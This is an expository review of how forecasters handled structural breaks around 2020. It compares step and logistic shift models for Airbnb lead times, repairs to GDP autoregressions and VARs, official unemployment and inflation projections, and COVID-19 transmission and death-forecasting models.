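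The two models also had different priors. The logistic's prior for κ had a median of about 0.6, which corresponds to a transition of roughly seven months. It gave values above 3 a probability of about 5%. The prior for the midpoint was centred on April 2020 with a standard deviation of four months. These priors are sensible, but with only a few months of data they can strongly affect a six-month forecast.

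The priors for the size of the shift also differ. On the log-ratio scale, a typical shift is about 1 under the logistic's prior and about 3 under the step's, if the step's coefficients have the same prior as the other regression coefficients. The logistic model would then pull uncertain estimates towards smaller shifts more strongly than the step model. For comparison, the North American estimate is 0.73.

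### One pandemic and one company

The 28 one-month forecasts of lead times contain much less information than 28 independent tests, because they cover the same seven months in four regions and each estimation sample adds only one month to the previous one. The ten shares in each forecast must also sum to one. If each forecast's ten intervals counted as a single independent outcome, the standard error of the step's 66.1% coverage would be about 9 points. That is probably too large, but treating all 280 intervals as independent would make the standard error far too small.

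The results also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version reported 87.1% coverage for the logistic in North America, while the later one reported between 78.6% and 81.4% in all four regions. The earlier version also had the logistic ahead at six months in North America, based on two forecasts. These changes don't reverse the main finding on coverage, but differences of a few points deserve little weight.

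All the forecasts also come from one pandemic and one company, where Katz works. The code for the model and simulations is public, but the booking data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the two applications.

Airbnb's bookings may also behave differently from those of a hotel with a fixed number of rooms. Katz (2026) points out in *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* that bookings depend on how many nights hosts offer as well as on what guests want. A rise in long stays could therefore partly reflect hosts' decisions, and a forecast of guests' behaviour alone would miss the next change in supply.

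The comparison of shapes also lacks a last-value forecast, which often does well after a break. *Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Guest Origin Markets in Platform Bookings* (Katz, 2026) included that benchmark when it tested the same type of model, without a break term, on the shares of guests from different countries. The forecasts ran up to six months ahead from 14 dates between January 2022 and April 2025. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points.

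| Destination | Dirichlet model | Exponential smoothing | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMEA | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| North America | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.63 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Latin America | 1.08 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The Dirichlet model clearly beat both simple methods in EMEA, and Diebold–Mariano tests confirmed the difference. In Asia-Pacific, repeating the last value was most accurate. Katz suggests that the Chinese share of bookings there was recovering so persistently that simple extrapolation captured most of the movement. A last-value forecast might also have been as accurate as the step and logistic models one month ahead in 2020.

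### How to isolate the effect of shape

An analyst could use Katz's model for most of a fairer comparison. Fixing κ at a very high value and τ between February and March 2020 turns the gate into a step without altering the change in precision or the priors for direction and size. The analyst could then compare four versions on the same forecasts.

| Version | Path | Change in precision | Uncertainty about timing |
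|---|---|---|---|
| A. Original step | Sudden | No | No |
| B. Logistic model with a very fast gate | Sudden | Yes | No |
| C. Logistic model with τ and κ fixed at the estimates for each forecast date | Gradual | Yes | No |
| D. Full logistic model | Gradual | Yes | Yes |

Comparing A with B would show the combined effect of the precision change and the priors. Comparing B with C would show the effect of the shape, and comparing C with D would show the effect of uncertainty about timing.

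The analyst should also widen B's intervals until they are as wide on average as D's, using a factor chosen from earlier forecasts. The analyst should then compare the two on coverage and on the energy score, which Katz already reports and which evaluates the whole forecast distribution. If the widened step matched the full logistic on both, the logistic's advantage would come from the width of its intervals rather than the shape of its path.

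## Output, unemployment and inflation after March 2020

In Katz's step and logistic models, bookings move to a new level and only the path differs. Forecasters of output and unemployment in 2020 first had to decide whether they would settle at new levels or return to their old ones. However deep a crash is, if it fully reverses, a model that treats it as a level shift will keep forecasting a slump after it has ended.

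### UK GDP and the wrong kind of indicator

Castle and colleagues ran into this problem with monthly UK GDP, which prompted their work on direct and induced shifts. They estimated a one-lag autoregression of log GDP on data from January 2019 to December 2020 and used it to forecast one month ahead from January 2021 to June 2022. The equation fit the 2020 data very badly but forecast well.

They then let their software add step indicators and one-month impulses at a 0.1% significance level. The software kept four steps, ending in February, May, July and October 2020, and three impulses, for April, October and December. The typical error within the sample fell to 0.2%, about the same as an autoregression's error in the calm years from 2012 to 2018. But the forecasts were far worse than those of the plain autoregression.

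Castle and colleagues consider overfitting, an unlucky starting date and changed dynamics as explanations, but the selected indicators suggest a more specific one. All four steps are zero after October, and December has its own impulse, so November 2020 is the only month left to determine the constant in the forecasting equation. England was in its second lockdown that month, so the forecasts for the next year and a half used a constant that reflected lockdown conditions.

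The plain autoregression did better because it depends less on knowing the level. Its estimated coefficients are

log GDP_t = 0.931 + 0.796·log GDP_{t−1}

These estimates imply an equilibrium mean of about 96 on the GDP index, which is probably about 6 points too low. But a forecast for next month puts only a fifth of its weight on that mean, so the error lowers the forecast by little more than a point. Castle and colleagues also note that the estimate of ρ drifts towards 1 after unmodelled shifts, but here it has moved only part of the way, to 0.80.

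Their two-stage method for telling direct from induced shifts did not repair the GDP forecasts. (Its success with UK unemployment came from annual data and a break in 1974, so it is not evidence about the pandemic.) The repair was to remove every step and keep impulses for March and April 2020 only:

log GDP_t = 0.990 + 0.786·log GDP_{t−1} − 0.075·(March 2020) − 0.232·(April 2020)

The constant is now the same before and after the crash, so the model contains no level shift. Each impulse lasts one month, and its effect fades through the lagged term, like that of a pulse in intervention analysis. If GDP starts at its equilibrium mean, the equation puts it 25% below that mean in April, 16% below in June, 8% in September and 4% in December.

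Castle and colleagues chose these impulses after seeing the other forecasts fail, with help from a separate study of quarterly data. They conclude that changed dynamics did not cause the bad forecasts and that empirical modelling often requires judgement. That conclusion is fair but uncomfortable, because an analyst in December 2020 had to treat either November or February as normal, and the model that fitted the data better was based on the wrong choice.

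### Repairing vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression (VAR) models each of several series using the past values of all of them. A few extreme months can dominate its least-squares estimates. In March 2020 the US unemployment rate rose by 0.7 percentage points, about seven times its typical monthly change, and in April it rose by another 10 points.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, estimated a VAR of US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices on data from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated the spring of 2020 as ordinary data, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew without limit. Their solution was to scale the shocks:

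y_t = C + B₁·y_{t−1} + … + B₁₃·y_{t−13} + s_t·ε_t

Here y_t is the list of series, C holds the constants, the B terms hold the lag coefficients and ε_t is a shock of normal size. The multiplier s_t is 1 until February 2020 and takes separate values in March, April and May. After that, its excess over 1 shrinks by a constant fraction every month. Given values of s_t, the analyst divides each month's data by s_t and estimates the VAR as usual.

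The estimated multipliers were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. An observation's weight is proportional to 1/s_t², so April counted about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. The data ended in May and contained no information about how fast the turbulence would fade, so Lenza and Primiceri had to assume a rate, using a prior centred on 20% a month.

*Pandemic Priors*, by Cascaldi-Garcia, reports that Schorfheide and Song (2020) proposed dropping the extreme months of March to June 2020 because, without them, forecasts made after that period were about as good as those made before the pandemic. Cascaldi-Garcia instead gives each extreme month its own dummy variable, with a prior that controls how much of that month's information the dummy can absorb. If the dummy absorbs all of it, the result is the same as dropping the month. In his application, the best prior discounted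 most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

Another group of models lets volatility change throughout the sample. If volatility can only drift, one extreme month raises the model's volatility forecasts for a long time afterwards. Analysts can add an outlier term, a second multiplier that equals 1 in most months and is much larger in a few. The model can then fit April 2020 as a one-off without forecasting similar volatility for May 2021. This approach suits outliers at unknown dates, but forecasters knew the date of this one.

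The table shows the size of a typical shock that each method predicts, where a normal month is 1. It assumes a multiplier of 20 in May 2020, a decay of 20% a month for Lenza and Primiceri, and an outlier model that attributes all three spring months to outliers.

| Method | June 2020 | December 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme months dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lenza and Primiceri | 16 | 5 | 2.3 |
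| Drifting volatility | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Drifting volatility with outliers | 1, barring another outlier | 1, barring another outlier | 1, barring another outlier |

None of these methods changes the constants or the lag coefficients at the break. They all assume that the economy's long-run behaviour is what it was in February 2020 and that the crash will fade as earlier shocks did. They differ in how much uncertainty they attach to the forecast in the meantime. Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping the pandemic months gave almost the same coefficients as their own method, but much narrower forecast intervals. Their working paper states that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it may do so.

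The later data support wider intervals, at least for a few months. *Recovering from COVID* (Stock and Watson, 2025) reports that unemployment fell from 14.8% in April 2020 to 6.9% in October. It fell by 1.3 points a month, 13 times the typical change. Some of the fall was a predictable rebound, but a model with shocks of normal size would have produced intervals that were far too narrow. Over the next six months the rate fell by about 0.13 points a month, which is close to normal. The volatility of unemployment therefore declined faster than Lenza and Primiceri had assumed.

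### Seasonal adjustment in a crash

Forecasters mostly work with seasonally adjusted data, and Stock and Watson note that the spikes of 2020 caused problems for multiplicative adjustment, which divides each figure by a seasonal factor. With a factor of 0.9, for example, 225,000 weekly claims for unemployment benefits become 250,000, an addition of 25,000. In early April 2020 there were about 6 million claims in a week, and the same factor would add 667,000, more than twice the usual total. An additive method would have added the same number of claims as in any other year.

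The crash can also distort the seasonal factors. If the software attributes a tenth of a 25% fall in April 2020 to the time of year, it will overstate the adjusted figure for April 2021 by about 2.5%. A statistical office can prevent this by coding the month as an outlier. But it has to publish before anyone can tell an additive outlier from a level shift, so its first choice of code is provisional. Changing the code once later months are available revises figures that forecasters have already used.

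### How fast did forecasters expect unemployment to fall?

In June 2020 the members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and the regional bank presidents each projected unemployment for the next three years. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Projections materials, accessible version* (2020) gives their median projection for the fourth quarter of 2020 as 9.3%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, projected 10.5% in *An Update to the Economic Outlook* (2020), published in July. The Federal Reserve later recorded an average of 6.8% for that quarter.

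The Fed's median longer-run projection for unemployment was 4.1%, so the share of the excess over 4.1% that remained after a further year measures the assumed speed of adjustment. The table includes the June 2020 Blue Chip survey of private forecasters, as Lenza and Primiceri report it.

| Source | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | Excess over 4.1% left after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, June | 9.3% | 6.5% | 46% |
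| Blue Chip, June | 9% | 7% | 59% |
| CBO, July | 10.5% | 7.6% | 55% |
| Outcome | 6.8% | 3.9% (December) | None |

The forecasters expected about half of the remaining excess unemployment to disappear during 2021. CBO expected progress to slow sharply after that, with unemployment at 6.9% at the end of 2022, 5.9% at the end of 2024 and 4.4% at the end of 2030.

These forecasts were optimistic by historical standards. Stock and Watson cite a finding that unemployment fell by about a tenth of its level each year in earlier postwar expansions. At that pace, a rate of 14.8% in April 2020 would still have been about 12.5% at the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve's median forecast implied that unemployment would fall by 30% of its level in 2021 alone, about three times the usual pace, but it fell even faster.

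Unemployment was 2.5 points below the Fed's median projection for 2020 and about the same amount below it for 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2022) puts the typical error of summer forecasts at 0.8 points for the same year and 1.4 for the next. Those figures cover 2002 to 2021, including the pandemic. A single miss of 2.5 points would account for almost half of the total squared error used to calculate the 0.8 figure. Unemployment was also lower than any Fed participant had projected, since the lowest projections were 7.0% for 2020 and 4.5% for 2021.

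CBO explained that its projections averaged possible outcomes, including one in which the rapid initial recovery continued until output returned to its potential. If unemployment is equally likely to be 5% or 10%, the average is 7.5%, which is neither of the possible outcomes. CBO's slow average path therefore does not mean that it considered a slow recovery the most likely outcome, but anyone who planned around the published path would still have planned for a slow recovery.

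CBO also assumed that laws would stay as they were, so its forecast left out the relief acts of December 2020 and March 2021. Those acts and the vaccines help explain why unemployment was so low at the end of 2021. They explain very little of the error for the fourth quarter of 2020, because vaccination began on 14 December and the first act became law on 27 December.

### What forecasters learned over the summer

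The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters shows how expectations changed as data arrived. The table compares the median forecasts from the *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) and the *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

| Period forecast | Second-quarter survey | Third-quarter survey |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
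| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 2021 average | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 2022 average | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 2023 average | 5.1% | 5.3% |

The forecasters lowered their estimate for the current quarter by almost 3 points but hardly changed their forecasts for 2021 and beyond. They seem to have concluded that the easy part of the recovery had come early and the hard part would take as long as before. Their new forecast fell in almost a straight line, by 0.5 or 0.6 points a quarter, to 7.8% in the third quarter of 2021.

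Forecasters were right that the recovery would slow down, but it slowed at a much lower unemployment rate than they expected. Stock and Watson divide the fall in unemployment into three phases: very fast until October 2020, slower until April 2021, then fast again until December 2021. A logistic curve would fall slowly, then fast, then slowly again. A geometric curve would fit the first two phases but not the third. None of the standard shapes describes the whole path.

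The forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's second-quarter survey were also unsure, and gave a 29% probability that unemployment would average at least 10% in 2021. Unemployment averaged less than that, but one outcome isn't enough to show that 29% was too high.

### When the old forecast was better

The Fed's last output projections before the pandemic were published in December 2019, when no one had reason to expect it, so they provide a forecast with no break for comparison. The table compounds the yearly growth rates to give real GDP relative to its level in the fourth quarter of 2019. The outcomes come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2024).

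| Projection | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, December 2019 | +2.0% | +3.9% | +5.8% |
| Federal Reserve, June 2020 | −6.5% | −1.8% | +1.6% |
| CBO, July 2020 | −5.9% | −1.4% | +0.8% |
| Outcome | −1.1% | +4.2% | +5.0% |

The projection from before the pandemic was closer to actual output than the June 2020 projection at the end of each of the three years. Its unemployment projection for 2020 was less accurate than the June one, at 3.5% when the actual rate was 6.8%, but its projection of 3.6% for 2021 was much more accurate. Data revisions don't explain the result for output. An earlier vintage of the data from the Federal Reserve put growth in 2020 at −1.5% instead of −1.1%, but total growth over the three years is about 5% in both vintages.

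The Fed had reason to take the crash into account. In June 2020 nobody knew that an effective vaccine would arrive within the year, and a forecast of a full recovery would have been a guess. But in its June projections the Fed treated much of the loss as lasting, and most of the loss was gone by the end of the year. The comparison shows how large forecast errors can be when forecasters carry a temporary fall into the long run.

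### Inflation and breaks at the end of the sample

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with inflation, predicting too little. In June 2020 the Fed's median projection for consumer price inflation in 2021 was 1.6%, and no participant expected more than 2.0%. CBO projected 1.3%. In the Philadelphia Fed's third-quarter survey, inflation forecasts for the next ten years were the lowest in the survey's history. Inflation rose above 5% by the end of 2021.

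Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detection of Structural Breaks*, examine whether statistical tests could have warned the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, which both regarded the surge in inflation as temporary and did not tighten policy until 2022. They argue that the usual tests were of no use because they ignore the common knowledge that a huge shock had just occurred. Such tests have very little power to detect a break at the end of the sample. They propose treating the shock as a reason to suspect a break and repeating the test as each new observation arrives. Their simulations suggest that this method would have detected a break in inflation by the end of 2020.

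Chow's test can detect a break sooner when the date is known. With 96 months of data before a break that shifts the mean by 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, and ignoring the effect of noise on the averages, the F statistic passes 3.84, the critical value for a known date, after two months. It passes 8.85, the critical value for an unknown date, after five months. A search that leaves out the last 15% of the sample cannot place a break at the right date until 17 months after it, which for a break in March 2020 is the summer of 2021. Inflation is autocorrelated, so these delays would be longer in practice.

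An earlier warning may not have changed much, because repeated testing produces false alarms. Ten independent monthly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of cases where nothing had changed. Recursive tests share most of their data, so the rate would be lower, but the analyst would still need a stricter critical value.

A more serious problem is that a test can detect a break without showing where inflation is heading. In late 2020 inflation was unusually low, and forecasters in the third-quarter survey expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to be 0.8% for the year. A break detected then might well have looked like a downward shift. The test also would not have shown how long the surge would last, which is what the central banks misjudged. Hall and colleagues make a good case for testing early after a large shock to detect a break, but their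 case does not extend to forecasting the new level.

### How much of the shift lasted?

Stock and Watson's study is the most thorough reassessment of the US recovery so far. It applies a dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many series by a few common factors, to 128 monthly and 23 quarterly series. The model estimated on pre-pandemic data failed completely in 2020, getting even the direction of many changes wrong.

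Stock and Watson then added one new factor for COVID and left the old relationships unchanged. From March 2020 to December 2021, a single COVID shock accounts for 95% of the variation in unemployment, 97% in employment growth and 75% in consumption. Although they estimated the shock from economic data alone, it follows the waves of COVID deaths and then fades as people adapt and vaccines arrive. By late 2022 it had largely disappeared. They conclude that the economy's normal dynamics had never changed and that the shock had only hidden them.

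This supports the two impulses for UK GDP and the VAR repairs, which also kept the old coefficients. But the percentages measure how well the model explains data it was fitted to, and the model would not have forecast the path of the shock in June 2020. Stock and Watson caution that the period since the pandemic is too short for firm conclusions.

According to Stock and Watson, the recovery after March 2020 was the first in the United States since 1960 in which GDP returned to its pre-recession trend, while GDP in the euro area did not. A forecast based on earlier recessions would have predicted a permanent loss of output, which would have been wrong for the United States but right for the euro area.

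The lasting shift in unemployment is close to zero. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) forecasts rates of 4.2% to 4.3% for the coming quarters, compared with the 4.1% that Fed participants gave as the longer-run rate in June 2020. CBO had not expected a rate that low before the end of 2030.

Public debt rose by 17.4 percentage points of GDP between the first and third quarters of 2020 and did not return to its old level. Stock and Watson regard this increase as the pandemic's greatest macroeconomic legacy. The mix of consumer spending also shifted sharply, which the totals don't show. Adjusted for inflation, Americans were spending 9.4% more on durable goods by June 2020 than in February, while spending on services took years to recover fully.

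## Infection forecasts in 2020 and the speed of the fall in transmission

Forecasters of output and unemployment could see the 2020 crash in monthly data, but epidemic forecasters were trying to follow a level shift in transmission, which nobody can observe directly. Its effects appear in reported cases and deaths days or weeks later, and these delays make a sudden change look gradual.

### From transmission to deaths

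The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Infections grow while R is above 1 and shrink while it is below 1. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that R averaged 3.8 in eleven countries before governments intervened and 0.66 by 4 May 2020. In their model,

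new infections today = R_t × (weighted sum of recent daily infections)

where the weights reflect how infectious people are a given number of days after catching the virus. If R falls by 80% overnight, so do new infections.

Deaths respond much later. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution in which the median time from infection to death is about 23 days, and 80% of fatal cases take between 13 and 43 days. Suppose 100 people a day catch an infection that will kill them, and this number then falls to 20 and stays there. The table shows the expected deaths if the fall happens overnight, and if it is spread evenly over two weeks centred on the same day.

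| Days after the change | Deaths per day, overnight fall | Deaths per day, two-week fall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 98 |
| 14 | 89 | 87 |
| 21 | 67 | 68 |
| 28 | 48 | 49 |
| 42 | 28 | 29 |

The overnight step in infections becomes an S-shaped curve in deaths, which takes about 30 days to go from 10% to 90% of the change. The two columns never differ by more than about 3 deaths a day, while the random variation in a daily count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10. Analysts in a country with ten times as many deaths would have a better chance of distinguishing the two, but only if they knew the distribution of delays from infection to death almost exactly.

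Infections are reported as cases sooner than as deaths, but the delay varies for both, so a fitted case curve should not jump on the day of an intervention. Gelman (2020), in *BMJ update*, raised this problem with a study whose fitted curves did jump. The researchers replied that their model allowed both the level and the slope to change, and that they were mainly interested in the slope.

### A step on the day of each intervention

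Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from deaths because testing missed most infections. They used daily deaths up to 4 May 2020, almost 129,000 in total, and the dates of five kinds of intervention: school closures, bans on public events, isolation of cases, advice on social distancing, and lockdowns. Their model for R was

R_t = R_0·exp(−α₁·I₁ − α₂·I₂ − … − β·I_last)

Each I is a step indicator that equals 1 once an intervention is in force. The α's are the same in every country, but R_0 and β vary by country, where β is an extra effect for whichever intervention came last. R can therefore change only on the day of an intervention.

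By these estimates, lockdowns reduced R by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). The model could not separate the effects of the other interventions. Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that the interventions together prevented 3.1 million deaths, compared with a scenario in which R stayed at its starting value. They acknowledge that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, because people would have changed their behaviour.

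The final level of R is better supported than the path it took. Flaxman and colleagues estimated R at 0.68 for France and 0.71 for Germany. Researchers using French hospital records estimated 0.67, and Germany's public health institute reported 0.76 from case notifications.

Flaxman and colleagues also tested the model's forecasts on 14 days of deaths that they had left out of the fit. This is a reasonable test of short-run death forecasts but a weak one of the assumed shape. If infections are steady, about 97% of the deaths in the next 14 days will be among people who are already infected, so the forecast hardly depends on how R changes during those days.

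### Which intervention gets the credit?

Most of the countries introduced their interventions within days of each other, which makes the effects hard to separate. Critics reran the published code and found that the model attributed nearly all of the fall in R to whichever intervention came last. In ten countries that was the lockdown, and the ban on public events had an estimated effect of less than 2%. In Sweden, which never locked down, the model attributed a 71% fall in R to the same ban.

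The critics then changed which Swedish intervention counted as the last. The choice was partly arbitrary, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and closed high schools and universities but not elementary schools. Each time, the intervention they counted as the last received most of the credit for reducing transmission. The critics did not doubt that the interventions as a whole had reduced it.

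They also pointed out that during an epidemic nobody knows whether the latest intervention will be the last, so forecasters don't know where to put the extra parameter.

Flaxman and colleagues had already conceded part of this in their paper, writing that the close timing made the individual effects of the other interventions impossible to identify. They defended the lockdown estimate by reporting that it stayed large in every country when they let the effect differ freely between countries. That check removes the assumption that lockdowns worked equally well everywhere, but it still assumes that R moved in steps, so it cannot show whether R had already been falling before the lockdowns.

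### Changes that take a few days

Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues studied reported cases in Germany up to 21 April in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020). Their model divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infected people pass on the virus at a rate λ and recover at a rate μ, so at the start of an epidemic R is λ/μ and the number of active infections grows at a rate of λ − μ per day. The model allows λ to change three times, each time linearly over a short period. The table uses the paper's estimate of 0.13 for μ.

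| Start of the change | New λ | R | Daily growth in active infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any change) | 0.43 | 3.3 | +30% |
| 7 March | 0.25 | 1.9 | +12% |
| 16 March | 0.15 | 1.2 | +2% |
| 24 March | 0.09 | 0.7 | −3% |

These dates are close to those of three government measures: the cancellation of large events, the closure of schools and many shops, and a ban on most social contact. But Dehning and colleagues centred their priors for the dates on these same measures, with a standard deviation of three days for the first and one day for the other two.

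They had also assumed that the changes were quick. The prior for the length of each ramp had a median of 3 days, with 95% of its probability between about 1.7 and 5.4 days. The estimated length was also 3 days, so the data added little to the prior. In their simulations, ramps of 1, 7 and 14 days centred on the same date gave similar case numbers.

The number of changes is almost as hard to determine. Dehning and colleagues compared models by leaving out one observation at a time and measuring how well each model predicted it. Lower scores are better:

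| Changes in λ | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 927 | 9 |
| 1 | 819 | 16 |
| 2 | 796 | 17 |
| 3 | 787 | 17 |

Models with some change in transmission fit the data clearly better than the model with none, but the models with two and three changes differ by less than one standard error. The two-change model does nearly as well because its second ramp is longer and covers part of the third, so one slow change fits these data about as well as two quick ones.

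This model is useful to forecasters mainly because it can include an intervention before its effect appears in the data. The estimated delay between infection and report was 11.4 days. By 1 April, Dehning and colleagues had evidence for the first two changes and had predicted the third by assuming that each measure would roughly halve λ. The forecast depends heavily on that assumption, because over two weeks, growth of 12% a day multiplies active infections by 4.9, growth of 2% by 1.3, and a decline of 3% by 0.65.

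The speed a forecaster assumes can also lead them to misjudge whether a wave is over. New infections equal λ times the number of active infections, so they drop as soon as λ does, even if R is still above 1. If λ halves overnight from 0.41 and μ is 0.12, new infections also halve, but then grow by 8.5% a day and return to their old level after about eight and a half days. A forecaster who extrapolated from the drop would wrongly predict that the epidemic was ending.

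The same arithmetic partly explains a disagreement about Germany. In *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021) estimated daily infections from symptom onset dates and estimated the change points from the data. They found that infections went from increasing strongly to decreasing between 9 and 13 March. Dehning and colleagues say that the decline began only after the third change, around 24 March. But their estimates imply that daily new infections peaked around 16 March, when λ fell by 40%, and were still about 30% below that peak on 24 March. The two studies therefore differ by several days, rather than two weeks, on when new infections peaked.

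### Letting transmission move freely

Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, refitted Flaxman and colleagues' model to deaths in English hospitals, mainly by replacing the steps in R with a smooth curve that could bend at any time. In the original model, infections rose until the eve of the UK lockdown on 24 March. In the refitted model, infections were already falling by then and R was below 1. Wood's simpler method, which has no model of transmission, gave the same result and put Sweden's peak only a day or two after the UK's.

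Wood's method assumes that infections follow a smooth curve, so he tested how it would perform if they had instead fallen in a step. He simulated infections that doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped overnight to a fifth of their peak. The method put the peak two or three days before lockdown, when it was really one day before, so it erred in the direction a critic would expect, but only by a day or two.

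He also tried a model with a built-in drop at lockdown. It estimated a large drop even when he had simulated the data from a smooth curve, and again when he moved the built-in drop to a different date. This result is the more worrying of the two for anyone using step indicators, because a large and apparently precise step can come entirely from including one in the model.

Wood and colleagues give another reason why R should not stay constant after a lockdown. Suppose 90% of infections are among people at home, who infect 0.3 others each, and 10% are among key workers, who infect 0.95 each, and that the two groups don't mix. Average R is 0.37 at first. Infections die out faster among people at home, so key workers make up a growing share, and average R rises to 0.64 after two rounds of infection and 0.90 after four. Neither a step nor a logistic transition can reproduce this fall and later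 rise in R.

In their 2025 reassessment, Wood and colleagues applied the smooth method to ten countries. Infections peaked at the same time as a lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the other waves, they peaked before a lockdown or began to fall without one. R had dropped sharply before every first lockdown, but by then it was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands.

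The best support for the English result comes from a large study that tested a random sample of people for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms had begun. This evidence does not depend on the delay from infection to death, and it places the peak slightly earlier than the death data do.

Lockdowns could still have had an effect, and Wood and colleagues think they made infections fall faster and further. How much further is still uncertain. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 rapid review, found 22 studies of national lockdowns, 21 of them modelling studies, and rated the evidence as low.

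### A death curve with a built-in end

Early in the pandemic, the White House and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used death forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that the institute fitted an S-shaped curve called the error function to cumulative deaths:

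total deaths by day t = (p/2)·[1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the ceiling, β is the midpoint and α sets the speed, corresponding to Δ, τ and κ in a logistic transition. As with any S-curve, data from before the midpoint give little information about the ceiling p.

As total deaths approach the curve's ceiling, daily deaths must approach zero, and because the curve is symmetric, they fall as fast as they rose. In a real epidemic, the two speeds can differ, because the rise depends on R before the interventions and the fall depends on R after them. At the rates estimated for Germany, infections take about 9 days to rise tenfold and 76 days to fall by 90%.

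Suppose daily deaths rise from 200 to a peak of 2,000 in 20 days. The table compares daily deaths after the peak under the error function, a logistic curve, and a steady decline of 3% a day.

| Days after the peak | Error function | Logistic | Decline of 3% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 1,088 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 6 | 591 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.1 | 322 |

The logistic curve is also symmetric, and its wave ends almost as abruptly. Choosing between the two S-curves therefore matters much less here than using a symmetric curve with a ceiling in the first place.

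IHME's March forecast did poorly at longer horizons, and the Cleveland Fed suggests that the forced symmetry may be one reason. The forecast also missed the second wave, which a single S-curve cannot produce. Projections from May and June closely matched deaths into mid-July, but they were made after the first peak, so they don't show that an error function could have forecast the decline before it began.

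Modelling the mechanism of transmission did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Researchers at Ohio State University modelled how the virus spreads through networks of contacts, but their long-range forecasts from March were no better and also missed the second wave.

### Forecasts without a theory of transmission

Castle, Doornik and Hendry began publishing robust forecasts of cases and deaths in March 2020. In an epidemic, such forecasts have to adapt to the growth rate as well as the level. If cases keep growing by 30% a day, repeating the latest count underestimates next week's count by a factor of 6.3, while extending the latest growth rate is accurate. If growth then slows to 12%, the first one-week forecast still extends the 30% rate and is too high by a factor of 2.8. Later forecasts are correct once the new growth rate is visible in the data.

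Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, tested whether modelling transmission improves case forecasts. They forecast cases one and two weeks ahead in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York, every week from March 2020 to March 2021, using the previous eight weeks of data. Two of their five models estimate R, and the other three use only patterns in the case counts.

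The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to a whole forecast distribution. The researchers also measured how well each model warned of surges, defined as weeks when cases rose by more than 25%. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a model assigned a higher risk to a random surge week than to a random ordinary week, where guessing would score 50.

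| Model | How it handles change | Surges, 1 week ahead | Surges, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | Estimates R from the last 7 days and holds it constant | 76 | 68 |
| EpiNow2 | Lets R follow a smooth random curve | 73 | 66 |
| SARIMA | Autoregression on weekly differences | 77 | 70 |
| Prophet | Straight-line trend whose slope can change abruptly | 82 | 78 |
| Gaussian process | Lets log cases follow a smooth random curve | 79 | 74 |

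The Gaussian process had the best overall score at both horizons and in all six states, although its lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant at two weeks. Prophet, which allows sudden changes in growth, was the best at predicting surges but had the worst overall score. A model that quickly extends each new slope predicts more surges but also makes larger errors when the slope doesn't last.

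Banholzer and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how the disease spreads did not improve short-term forecasts. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the European study of interventions, so they had no obvious reason to favour the simpler models. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) similarly reports that statistical models had a slight advantage in earlier forecasts of seasonal flu and dengue. But the six-state test used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time, and it left out the simplest robust benchmarks.

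Coverage did not depend on whether a model included transmission. EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process had good coverage, with intervals that were if anything too wide. The other three models' intervals were too narrow.

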